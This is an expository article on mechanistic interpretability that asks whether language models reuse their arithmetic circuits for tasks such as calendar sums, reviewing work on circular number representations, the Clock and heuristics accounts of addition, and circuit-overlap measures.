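# Whether language models reuse their arithmetic mechanisms for other tasks, and what evidence would show it

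## How language models represent and add numbers

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and it learns to add through this training. Even open models of modest size complete "47 + 36 =" correctly most of the time without writing out any working. Researchers have traced which internal parts of such models produce the answer. This research is part of mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

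Some questions require addition even though they contain no plus sign. For example, working out that February is six months after August requires combining 6 with something that functions as an 8, because August is the eighth month. A model might use the same components for this question as for 6 + 8, or it might have learned a separate mechanism for calendars during training. This affects how much a finding about "a + b =" matters, because an explanation that also covers months, clock times and sums written in words explains far more of the model than one that covers only digits.

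### Inside a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or whole numbers, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector at each token position, called the residual stream, then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads from it and adds to it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) write the stream after a layer as the sum of the stream before it, the output of the layer's attention heads and the output of its MLP.

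Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a feed-forward block) works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons, 16,384 per layer in the open model GPT-J. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, based on how well the residual stream matches a fixed pattern. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that activation and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

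The model predicts the next token from the stream at the last token position. In "6 + 8 =", that position holds the equals sign. Its vector initially contains no information about either number, so attention heads must move information about the 6 and the 8 there before the model can add them at that position. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested where the answer appears in Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta. For each layer and position, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a quantity from activations. The probes recovered the answer with high accuracy only at the final position, and only from layer 16 onwards.

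A circuit is a subset of the model's components that accounts for its behaviour on one task. Researchers find these components with activation patching. They run the model on one prompt, save an activation, and insert it into a run on another prompt. Nikankin and colleagues would take one component's output on "21 + 17 =", insert it while the model processed "226 − 68 =", and measure how far the model's output probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. A large shift marks the component as important.

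Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many prompts. Researchers use it to check a circuit they have already found. When Nikankin and colleagues replaced everything outside their arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B with its average, the circuit kept 96% of the full model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. They used only prompts that the full model answers correctly, so the result doesn't cover the model's mistakes.

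### Numbers on circles

The obvious way to store a number is as a distance along a line, and models do have something like that. They also place numbers on circles. A Fourier feature with period T encodes the number n as the pair

cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)

which is a point on a circle. Each step from n to n + 1 turns the point by 360°/T, and after T steps it is back where it began. The angle therefore records the remainder of n after division by T. The usual periods, which Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, collect from earlier work, are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. All of them divide 100, which fits a diet of decimal numbers. For the number 17, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a post from an interpretability company, gives the positions as 1 on the period-2 circle, 2 on the period-5 circle, 7 on the period-10 circle and 17 on the period-100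 circle.

Numbers placed on a circle can be added by adding their angles. To compute 6 + 8 on a circle with period 10, where each unit is 36°, we add 216° for the 6 and 288° for the 8. The sum is 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°, the position of 4. With period 5, each unit is 72°, so after removing full turns, 6 is at 72° and 8 is at 216°. Their sum is 288°, which is again the position of 4. With period 2, every even number is at 0°, and 0° plus 0° is 0°, so the answer is even.

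The positions on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 fit 14, but they fit 4, 24 and 94 equally well, because all three circles return to their starting points after ten steps. A circle of period 20 separates 14 from 4. Each unit on it is worth 18°, so 6 + 8 lies at 108° + 144° = 252°, which is the position of 14, while 4 is on the opposite side at 72°. However, 34 is also at 252° on that circle. On a circle of period 100, no two whole numbers from 0 to 99 share a position, and 14 is at 50.4° while 4 is at 14.4°.

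Goodfire calls it something of an open question why models keep the small circles at all, but suggests that large circles are imprecise. The numbers 13 and 14 are only 3.6° apart on the period-100 circle, where a little noise is enough to confuse them, but they are at opposite ends of the period-2 circle. A large circle narrows the answer to a range of nearby numbers, and the small circles determine which number in that range is correct.

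The residual stream adds vectors, but adding two vectors does not add their angles. For example, the vectors for 6 and 8 on the period-10 circle sum to a vector at 252°, which is the position of their average, 7. Getting the correct angle requires products, as in the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, so some nonlinear part of the network must compute them, and MLP neurons are the natural candidates.

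Circles are also common but hard to interpret. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, including GPT-2, DeepSeek-V3 and word embeddings that predate transformers. Counts of how often each number token occurs in training text show the same spikes, with no model involved. The paper also compared a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on identical text. The LSTM had the stronger period-10 signal, but a linear probe recovered the last digit from it no better than chance. The transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. A spike at period 10 is therefore weak evidence that a model can use the last digit, and no evidence about which mechanism would use it.

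Another interpretation is that the circles represent digits. Levy and Geva's *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) used a separate circular probe for each digit of a number, and in the best layer of Mistral 7B these probes recovered every number in the validation set. For the units digit, this code is the same as the period-10 circle. For the tens digit, it differs from a period-100 circle because the digit changes only once every ten numbers, while the angle on a period-100 circle changes with every number.

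### Waves, clocks and rules of thumb

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how a pre-trained model adds in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on sums of two numbers up to 260 until it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They then converted each layer's output into scores for the possible answers. On the prompt "Put together 15 and 93", where the answer is 108, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and the MLP in layer 45 raised scores at intervals of ten. Most layers also favored numbers close to 108. Zhou and colleagues call the first kind of behavior classification, because it finds the answer's remainder, and the second approximation, because it finds the answer's rough size.

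Zhou and colleagues described the scores as sums of waves. A wave with period 520, as long as the whole range of answers, has a peak too broad to single out 108, but it favours the region around it. Short waves separate the candidates in that region. In this example, the five strongest waves together were enough to pick out the right number. To test whether the waves contribute to the model's answers across all the sums, the researchers filtered them out of different parts of the model. They counted waves with periods of roughly ten or less as short.

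| Outputs filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLPs | 5.9% | 27.1% |
| Attention only | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLPs only | 35.9% | 98.1% |

The MLPs evidently carry the size of the answer. The remainder depends more on attention, but the MLPs partly duplicate that role, because removing their short waves makes performance much worse once attention has lost them too. The errors fit this reading, since removing long waves from the MLPs left answers off by 10, 50 or 100, while removing short waves from attention left them off by less than 6.

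The same network, trained on addition from random weights, reached 94.4% accuracy, showed no such waves and often gave answers that were off by one. A smaller model, GPT-2-small, reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% when Zhou and colleagues gave it frozen number embeddings from a pre-trained model. Models thus learn the circular code from ordinary text, before any training on addition, and any task that involves numbers could in principle reuse it.

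Kantamneni and Tegmark worked with models that had received no extra training on arithmetic: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For two numbers from 0 to 99 these gave the right sum 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models store a number a as a helix, a shape that winds round while it moves forward. In their formula the residual stream at the number's token is a fixed matrix applied to the list

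[a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …]

with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The first entry is the line, the others are the circles. When they patched this fitted helix into the model in place of the real activation, it restored the right answer almost as well as the real activation did.

For addition itself they adopt the "Clock" algorithm, first proposed for one-layer transformers trained on nothing but modular addition. In GPT-J it runs as follows:

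1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, moves both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 read that helix and raise the score of the answer.

There is good evidence for what goes into step 3, the addition, and for what comes out. At some layers, a helix for a + b with nine parameters described the last-position stream better than a general-purpose fit with 27 dimensions. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough for 80% of the prompts, and the activity of those neurons rose and fell with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing that activity with fitted curves preserved roughly three quarters of the performance. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the addition itself happens. They suspect the model uses the trigonometric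 identity above, but they did not observe it multiplying cosines.

The Clock also fits Llama-3.1-8B less well than the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute this to its gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two values computed from the residual stream, and guess that such neurons favour other methods. This explanation is a little odd, because the trigonometric identity used in the Clock requires multiplication.

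GPT-J's mistakes also hint that it uses circles to add. Subhash Kantamneni reports in a blog post about the work that when GPT-J answers with a wrong number, the number is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. In these cases the last digit is right but the size is wrong, as in Zhou and colleagues' model without long waves. Zhou and colleagues also found that every wrong answer GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave in their tests was off by a multiple of 10. This evidence is only suggestive, because a schoolchild who adds in columns and forgets to carry makes the same error without using circles.

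Nikankin and colleagues concluded instead that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, a method they call a "bag of heuristics" and place between an algorithm and memorisation. They studied all four basic operations in Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. In Llama3-8B, the 200 most influential neurons per layer, about 1.5% of each MLP, were enough for high performance. The activations of many of these neurons show simple patterns when plotted against the two operands. One neuron fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and others respond to an even first operand or to an operand within some range. A matching procedure assigned 91% of the top neurons to at least one such pattern. For "226 − 68 =", many rules apply at once, and each slightly raises the model's score for 158 until their combined effect produces that answer.

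Their ablations support the idea, though one is less decisive than it looks. Switching off all neurons of one type cut accuracy by 29 points on average, from 95%, on prompts to which the rule applied, and by less on other prompts. A partial drop is expected if each rule only slightly shifts the answer, but many other arrangements would also produce one. In a better test, they used each prompt's operands and result to work out which rules should apply, ablated the best-matching neurons, and compared this with ablating equally many neurons that belonged to irrelevant rules. Ablating the relevant neurons had a far larger effect. The 91% figure still calls for caution because it depends on a list of patterns that people identified by eye, and on a threshold of 60% overlap between a neuron's strongest prompts and the pattern's.

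The Clock and heuristics studies both examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models doesn't explain the differences between their accounts. In both accounts, attention heads carry the operands to the last position, where a sparse set of MLP neurons produces the answer. The two accounts can also describe similar neurons in different terms. A neuron that fires for even results is a rule of thumb in the heuristics account and a reading of the period-2 circle in the Clock account. A neuron that fires for results between 150 and 180 is harder to explain with a short-period circle, but a wave with a long period also favours a range of neighbouring numbers.

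The main dispute is over whether the neurons carry out one procedure. On the Clock account, they share a code and jointly compute the sum for any pair of numbers. The heuristics account says the model instead relies on a collection of separate heuristics, and fails when these promote the right answer too weakly. Nikankin and colleagues regard Fourier features as part of a larger picture, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the Clock may be one of several methods working together. Zhou and colleagues disagree with the Clock account on a smaller point, how much attention contributes to computing remainders, but their extra training on addition may explain the difference. The circular representations of numbers are well established, but none of this work identified the operation performed on them.

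An adder that takes helices as input would work on months and weekdays, or anything else, if they reach the last position as helices, whatever the original wording. Rules tied to particular operands might or might not fire for "six" and "August" as they do for 6 and 8.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Besides numbers, language models also represent some calendar terms on circles. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, analysed GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. They grouped components that point in similar directions. In both models, one group held the days of the week and another the months, each arranged around a circle in calendar order. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century.

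Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions and 29 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125 and 31. GPT-2 answered only 10 and 8, even though it also represents months and weekdays in circles, so a circular representation is not enough to give a model this skill. Llama and Mistral both failed on bare prompts of the form "5 + 3 (mod 7)", so their skill with months and weekdays does not come from a general ability to do modular arithmetic.

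To test whether the two stronger models use the circle, Engels and colleagues intervened on it. They first fitted a circular probe, which maps the activation at the month's token to the point (cos(2πα/12), sin(2πα/12)), where α is the month's number, with 7 in place of 12 for weekdays. They then moved the activation to a different month's point, set everything outside the circle's plane to its average, and measured how much the model's preference shifted toward the correct answer for the new month. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as swapping the entire vector. Further experiments on Mistral, using points well inside and outside the circle, indicated that the angle identifies the day.

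Engels and colleagues also believed that the weekday circle was continuous. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" sat a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" a little towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same kind of shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the days by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days lie 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, like "very rainy", moved the days about as much. Moving the activation along the ring hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for a train. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. This does not rule out that the model uses the circle for calendar sums, since questions about whole days need only seven positions.

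If a model represents months on a circle and depends on that circle, it might add months by rotating around it, which Feucht and colleagues call a natural hypothesis. This would be the Clock algorithm with a period of 12, so each month would be worth 30°. August, the eighth month, sits at 240°, and adding six months adds 180°. The total is 420°, which is equivalent to 60°, the position of February.

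The model could also reach the same answer by treating August as the number 8, adding 6 as it would in any sum, and converting the resulting 14 to February. The intervention by Engels and colleagues cannot distinguish this method from rotation, because it changes the starting month at the month's own token, and both methods start there. They differ later, at the last token position, where rotation goes directly from August to February but ordinary addition must first produce 14. Feucht and colleagues looked for that 14 in Llama-3.1-8B.

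## What it means for a mechanism to be reused

Suppose Llama-3.1-8B produces 14 as an intermediate step when working out that six months after August is February. Different neurons could still produce the 14 in "6 + 8 =". Whether the model would then be reusing its arithmetic depends on which of three claims about reuse is meant.

The weakest claim of reuse is shared representation, which means that two tasks encode a quantity, such as August's month number, 8, in the same directions of the residual stream. Shared components means that both tasks depend on the same neurons, attention heads or connections. Shared computation means that these components also perform the same operation on the same kind of variable in both tasks. Only shared computation fits the ordinary idea of a model using its adder for something else.

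### What each claim predicts

If two tasks share a representation, a probe trained on one should work on the other. Gould, Ong and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1.4B in *Successor Heads* (2023). They trained a linear probe to read the last digit of numerals such as "32" from the output of the first MLP, then applied it to number words, ordinals, days, months and letters. The probe gave the correct last digit of the token's position in its sequence for 94 of 102 tokens.

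They also split each token's vector into a part for its position and a part for the sequence it belongs to. Combining the position of "February" with the sequence of "Monday" should then give "Tuesday". These combinations gave the right token for every pair in a held-out set. The position part even transferred from Roman numerals, which they had not used to fit the split. The exceptions were I, V and X, which are also ordinary letters.

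A model can use the same representation for two tasks but process it with different components, since every component in a layer reads from the same stream. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found something close to this in three models that accept both images and text. They posed five tasks in both formats, so a sum like "56 + 14" appeared as either typed text or a picture. In later layers, the vectors for an image came to resemble those for the matching text, but the components that mattered at those positions hardly overlapped between the two formats. The resemblance was between whole vectors, so it doesn't establish that the numbers themselves lay in the same directions.

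If two tasks share a component, ablating it should hurt both. This can happen even when the tasks are unrelated. Gould and colleagues studied an attention head in Pythia-1.4B that turns a token into its successor, such as Monday into Tuesday or 1 into 2. The same head helps to complete acronyms, which requires no counting. Researchers call a component with several unrelated roles polysemantic.

Whether a mechanism counts as reused also depends on the size of the component being considered. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) point out in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that two functions can pass through the same neuron using different weights, in which case the neuron does little more than carry signals.

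If two tasks share a computation, their intermediate results should be interchangeable. For example, copying the model's representation of 14 from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months should make the model answer February. But two separate adders could represent their sums in the same way, so researchers also have to show that the same neurons produce both sums. Feucht and colleagues argue that Llama-3.1-8B meets both conditions for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums.

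### Copies and look-alikes

A model might contain two adders that follow the same algorithm in different weights. Csordás and colleagues found separate adders in a deliberately simple case. They trained networks to take four numbers a, b, c and d and output both a + b and c + d, modulo 100, with separate input and output units for each sum. After training, they froze the weights and searched for the subset that each sum needed. In an LSTM, deleting the weights needed for a + b reduced accuracy on that sum to 2% and left c + d at 100%. In a feedforward network, the same test left a + b at 20% and c + d at 94%.

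The models that take images also seem to contain copies. Nikankin and colleagues divided the image and text circuits into components that process the data, the question and the final answer. The question parts of the two circuits shared only 12% of their components, after a correction for chance. Yet replacing the question part of one circuit with that of the other reduced performance only slightly, so different components were performing equivalent functions. Two mechanisms can therefore be interchangeable, or fit the same description of an algorithm, without this being evidence of reuse.

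Whether a model reuses a mechanism or duplicates it matters when the model learns something new. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network with one module that does arithmetic for calculus and another that does it for physics. If the network learns a more efficient way to do arithmetic in calculus, its arithmetic in physics doesn't improve. Similarly, if a model has separate adders for different tasks, a researcher could repair a faulty one and find that the model still gets its calendar sums wrong.

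Finding similar mechanisms in different models does not show that any one model reuses a mechanism. Gould and colleagues found attention heads that increment tokens in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. This suggests that training often arrives at the same design, but the models share no weights, and each could still contain several separate copies of that design.

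### Why one adder may not be enough

In an ordinary program, any line of code can call the same addition function as often as needed. A transformer can't do this within a single pass, because information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If an adder sits in layer 18 and one of its inputs becomes available only in layer 20, the model needs another adder higher up.

The model can get around this limit in two ways. The weights of layer 18 apply at every token position, so the model can compute several independent sums there in parallel. It can also write an intermediate result as text, and the next token then starts a new pass through all the layers, including layer 18. The limit still matters when one sum depends on the result of another and the model must answer without writing out intermediate results.

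A prompt might give several worked examples in an invented notation, where the model has to work out that each answer is the sum of two hidden numbers. The obvious method is to add the numbers in each example, check that the sums match the answers, and then add the numbers in the new question. The model can check the sums only after its adder has run, so adding the new numbers afterwards takes a second adder in a later layer.

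A model could avoid a second adder by speculatively computing the sum, the difference and perhaps other candidates in parallel at every position, including the last. It would compare these candidates with the answers in the examples, and later layers would then only need to select the kind that matched. A model that solves such puzzles might therefore have one adder or several, and we can only find out which by examining its internals.

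### Formats, operations and tasks

Reuse across formats means that one mechanism solves the same problem whether it appears as "6 + 8", as "six plus eight" or in a picture. The model must convert all of these into a common form early enough for the mechanism to use it. Reuse across operations means that addition and subtraction depend on the same parts, even though they produce different results from the same digits. Reuse across tasks would include using the addition mechanism to work out August plus six months, where the operation is the same but the subject matter is different.

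Success in one of these doesn't imply success in the others, and results from the small networks give some reason to expect differences. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks to add or multiply, using the same input and output units for both operations. The two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the layers between. From this and the double-addition experiment, they concluded that sharing depends more on where inputs enter and outputs leave than on what the network computes. If the same were true of language models, "6 + 8" would share more with "6 − 8" than with finding the month six months after August.

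### Do limited parameters favour reuse?

Goodfire offers a simple reason to expect an adder to serve several tasks: a network has a finite number of parameters in which to develop its abilities, so training rewards using them more than once. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The model's abilities compete for a limited number of parameters.
2. Calendar questions and plain sums call for the same operation.
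3. Connecting calendar questions to an existing adder costs less than building another.
4. Training finds the cheaper arrangement.

Competition for space strongly encourages reuse only when a network has little space left. Csordás and colleagues trained a network on a series of handwritten digit recognition tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They reset the first layer for each task so that it could easily learn to undo the shuffling, leaving the rest of the network to be reused. The network still shared few weights between tasks until it ran out of free ones. A large language model has far more to learn, but its arithmetic needs only a small fraction of its neurons, so a second adder might not take up much space.

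The premise of a common operation may not hold. With twelve months and offsets of one to twelve, there are only 144 possible questions, so a model could memorise all the answers without doing any addition.

To reuse a mechanism, a network also has to learn to route information to it. Csordás and colleagues suggest that their networks failed to share mechanisms because this routing is hard to learn, since the same weights have to move information to the right place and transform it. Transformers have attention heads to move information, which should help. But in a transformer trained to turn commands like "jump twice" into sequences of actions, the researchers still found weights that served only particular combinations of commands, although the same rules governed all of them.

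An input may also reach a shared part of the model too late for that part to be useful, even if sharing it saves parameters. In the models that take images, the vectors for an image come to resemble those for text only after attention has passed much of the information on. When Nikankin and colleagues copied these later vectors back into earlier layers, accuracy on images rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap to text. Doing the same with text prompts usually helped less, so the extra processing alone doesn't explain the gain.

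When two tasks share a part of the model, training on one can also affect the other. For example, training the model on months may alter weights it uses for plain sums, which wouldn't happen if each task had its own copy of that part.

Kumar and colleagues challenge the last premise. They hypothesise that ordinary training tends to split a single concept, such as "how to add numbers", into redundant pieces that are used separately in different contexts. Their evidence comes from small networks that each generate one image, such as a skull. Some came from an open-ended evolutionary search called Picbreeder, and others learned the same images through gradient descent, the standard training method. The outputs matched, but the evolved networks had a much more orderly internal structure. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that few of the networks that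 solve a given problem represent each regularity only once, so training may settle on a redundant solution simply because there are many more of them. However, these small image networks are very different from a language model trained on much of the internet, so the finding may not carry over.

A better argument for reuse may be that a module serving two tasks receives training from both, as Csordás and colleagues note. Plain numbers are presumably far more common in text than questions about what month it will be in half a year, so an adder already trained on numbers would need less further training to handle months. This would favour reuse even in a model with capacity to spare, provided that training can connect the adder to the month task.

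### A network that adds and subtracts

In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers only on arithmetic. Sixteen learned addition, seven learned subtraction and 23 learned both. Most had two or three layers with three or four attention heads each. Every digit was a separate token. The researchers added problems with long chains of carries, which early models had got wrong.

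Addition and subtraction consist of similar steps. To add, the network finds the last digit of the sum of each pair of digits and works out whether the pair produces a carry. In 555 + 448, the final pair makes 13 and produces a carry. The other two pairs each make 9, so they pass the carry on, and the answer is 1003. Subtraction uses the difference between the digits instead of their sum, and a borrow instead of a carry. When the answer is negative, as in 325 − 329, the network has to subtract the first number's digits from the second's.

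Nine of the mixed models started from random weights. Per million questions, the 5-digit model made no errors in addition or subtraction, and the 6-digit model made one addition error. Accuracy was lower with very long numbers, with 399 errors per million in addition and 4,164 in subtraction at 13 digits.

The other 14 models started with weights copied from a trained addition model, usually into a larger network, and were then trained on 80% subtraction and 20% addition questions. Quirke and colleagues counted the nodes that one of these models used for each kind of question. A node here is an attention head or a whole MLP layer at one token position.

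| Type of question | Nodes used, of 96 | Copied addition nodes used, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 61 | 42 |
| Subtraction, positive answer | 70 | 40 |
| Subtraction, negative answer | 53 | 29 |

At least 34 of the 48 copied nodes must therefore serve both addition and subtraction with a positive answer. Nodes that had computed the last digit of a sum typically learned to compute the differences in both directions as well, and nodes that had handled carries adapted to handle borrows.

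This is clear evidence of shared components, at the level of heads and layers. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small network, which has only 15 nodes at any position (four heads and one MLP in each of three layers). Shared computation is more doubtful, because the network computes the sum and the difference of two digits in parallel, as separate results, before its last layer selects one. When the researchers patched the state entering that layer from an addition question into a subtraction question, the output changed to the correct digit for addition 96% of the time.

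The last-layer MLPs also combine both carries and borrows with the digits, but the model represents carries and borrows differently. Both kinds of subtraction encode the borrow along almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 would mean identical. The carry direction in addition has a similarity of only about 0.21 to the borrow direction, so the two are nearly at right angles. Two operations can therefore share components without sharing a representation, and a probe trained on carries would probably miss the borrows. These similarities come from a single model.

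Learning both operations did not noticeably harm subtraction. Two subtraction-only models with two layers and three heads made 2 and 3,889 errors per million on 6-digit problems. A mixed model of the same shape, which had started from addition weights, made 5 per million. There are too few runs to conclude that learning addition helped, especially as the mixed model trained for longer.

Starting from an addition model makes the reuse less informative. Training changes weights in small steps, so a network that already has working parts for pairs of digits is likely to adapt them, whether or not it would have developed shared parts from random weights. Quirke and colleagues report that nodes also serve both operations in the models trained from random weights, and that result is more informative. The counts in the table, however, are for a model that started from an addition model.

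The copied parts also had to change. In one 6-digit model, the researchers restored the addition weights in both heads and MLPs every 100 training steps, and the model made 3,120 errors per million in subtraction. The 6-digit models that could adapt the copied weights freely made five or fewer. Training therefore rebuilt the existing adder to do both addition and subtraction, rather than leaving it unchanged for subtraction to use.

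Quirke and colleagues had identified the nodes partly by ablating them one at a time, which missed some. In a 6-digit mixed model, they kept only the identified nodes and replaced the rest with their averages. Addition retained 89% of its accuracy, but subtraction retained only about 50% for positive answers and 37% for negative ones. Restoring roughly ten attention heads in the last layer raised subtraction to at least 94%. These heads deliver the borrow, and removing any one has almost no effect because the others compensate.

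## Shared components: what overlap between circuits shows

Quirke and colleagues could count the shared nodes in their networks because there were so few. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) reports more than 79,000 connections between components in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for each connection, so most comparisons of circuits in language models use a faster approximation called attribution patching.

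### How attribution patching finds a circuit

Attribution patching starts with a pair of prompts, such as "6 + 8 =" and "6 + 5 =", and a measure of how strongly the model prefers 14 to 11, usually the difference between their logits. Instead of copying a component's activation from the second prompt into the first and rerunning the model, the method estimates what that swap would do:

estimated effect = (activation on the second prompt − activation on the first) × gradient

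The gradient is the rate at which the preference changes as the activation changes. If a neuron's activation is 2 on the first prompt and 5 on the second, and the gradient is −0.1, the swap should lower the preference for 14 by about 0.3. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all components. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored every connection in a model with two forward passes and one backward pass. On average, this recovered known circuits better than the slower automated methods.

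The estimate assumes that the effect grows in a straight line, and it can miss important components when it doesn't. *AtP* (2024) describes two ways this happens. If an attention head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, its gradient is close to zero, so the head looks unimportant even if a full swap would redirect it. A component can also help the answer by one route and harm it by another, and the two effects may cancel in the estimate. A common variant, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), reduces the error from assuming a straight line by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs.

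Researchers average each connection's scores over many prompts and keep the connections that score highest. Some keep a fixed share, such as the top 1%, and others keep adding connections until the circuit reproduces most of the model's performance. Either way, the size of the circuit depends on the cut-off they choose.

### Measuring overlap and faithfulness

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits A and B is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union:

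J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap between two circuits is the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. If a model has 100,000 neurons and we take the top 1% for each of two tasks, we get two sets of 1,000. If they share 250 neurons, there are 1,750 neurons in at least one set, so the overlap is 250/1,750, or 0.143, even though each set shares a quarter of its members with the other. Two random sets of this size would share only about 10 neurons, for an overlap of 10/1,990, or 0.005, so 0.143 is about 28 times what chance would give.

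If two random sets each contain a fraction p of the components, their expected overlap (shared components divided by the components in either set) is about p/(2 − p). This rises with p and reaches 0.053 when each set contains 10% of the components, so an overlap score means little without the cut-off used to choose the sets. Unequal set sizes also limit the score. If one task needs 100 neurons and all of them are among the 1,000 that another task needs, the overlap is only 0.1.

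The Jaccard index gives every component the same weight, whatever it contributes. Cross-task faithfulness measures performance instead. Researchers run the model on prompts from task A, keep the circuit they found for task B, and replace everything else with activations from a corrupted prompt that has a different answer. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

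f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the difference in logits between the right answer and the corrupted one, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A score of 1 matches the full model and 0 matches an empty circuit, though scores can fall outside this range.

Even a task's own circuit may score below 1 on that task, so *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) divides the score of B's circuit on task A by the score of A's own circuit, F(A, B)/F(A, A). For example, Rai and colleagues found an addition circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that scored 0.92 on addition. Their circuit for remembering which object is in which box scored 0.12 on addition, so its normalised score is 0.12/0.92, or 0.13.

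High overlap does not guarantee high faithfulness. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared automatically extracted circuits with ones researchers had mapped by hand. For a task about who receives an object in a sentence, the smallest automatic circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-mapped nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. For a task about comparing years, the figure was 51%. A circuit can have nearly all the right nodes and still lack a connection that the rest depend on. In a third task, on matching verbs to their subjects, one circuit probably performed poorly because it lacked a single connection, from the input to the first MLP.

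### Early evidence of reuse

GPT-2 small usually completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) traced this to a circuit in which attention heads carry the start year to the last position, where the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 raise the scores of later years. When they fed the rest of the model a prompt whose start year ended in 01, the circuit kept 89.5% of the model's performance, measured as the total probability of valid years minus that of invalid ones.

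The same circuit kept 98.8% of the model's performance on new prompts where something "started" in one year and "ended" in another, and 88.9% on prompts about price ranges. It kept 67.8% on a rising list of years, and adding one more MLP and two heads raised that to 90.3%.

The circuit's mistakes are better evidence of reuse. The correct completion is a smaller number when a sentence gives the year a war ended and then the year it started, or when it describes a period from 732 BC to a later year BC. In both cases, GPT-2 wrongly favours larger numbers, using the same circuit. If it had learned a separate mechanism for each kind of sentence, we would have little reason to expect this error. On "1732 is smaller than 17", however, the model repeats 32 and relies on different heads and MLPs, although the circuit could have produced a correct answer. Whether the model uses the circuit seems to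 depend more on familiar wording than on the need to compare numbers. Hanna and colleagues also point out that the circuit's MLPs might simply have memorised which years come after which.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks that look less alike. In indirect-object identification, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at the school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and must answer "Matthew". In Colored Objects, it reads a list of objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must name the colour of one of them. GPT-2 Medium always ranked the right name above the wrong one, but gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time.

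In both tasks, some attention heads detect a repeated word, and later "mover" heads copy the answer from the text. Between these steps, "inhibition" heads in the names task steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while other heads in the colours task direct them towards the object in the question. The two circuits contain 32 heads between them and share 25, which gives the reported overlap of 78%. GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads, so random sets of the same sizes would share about two.

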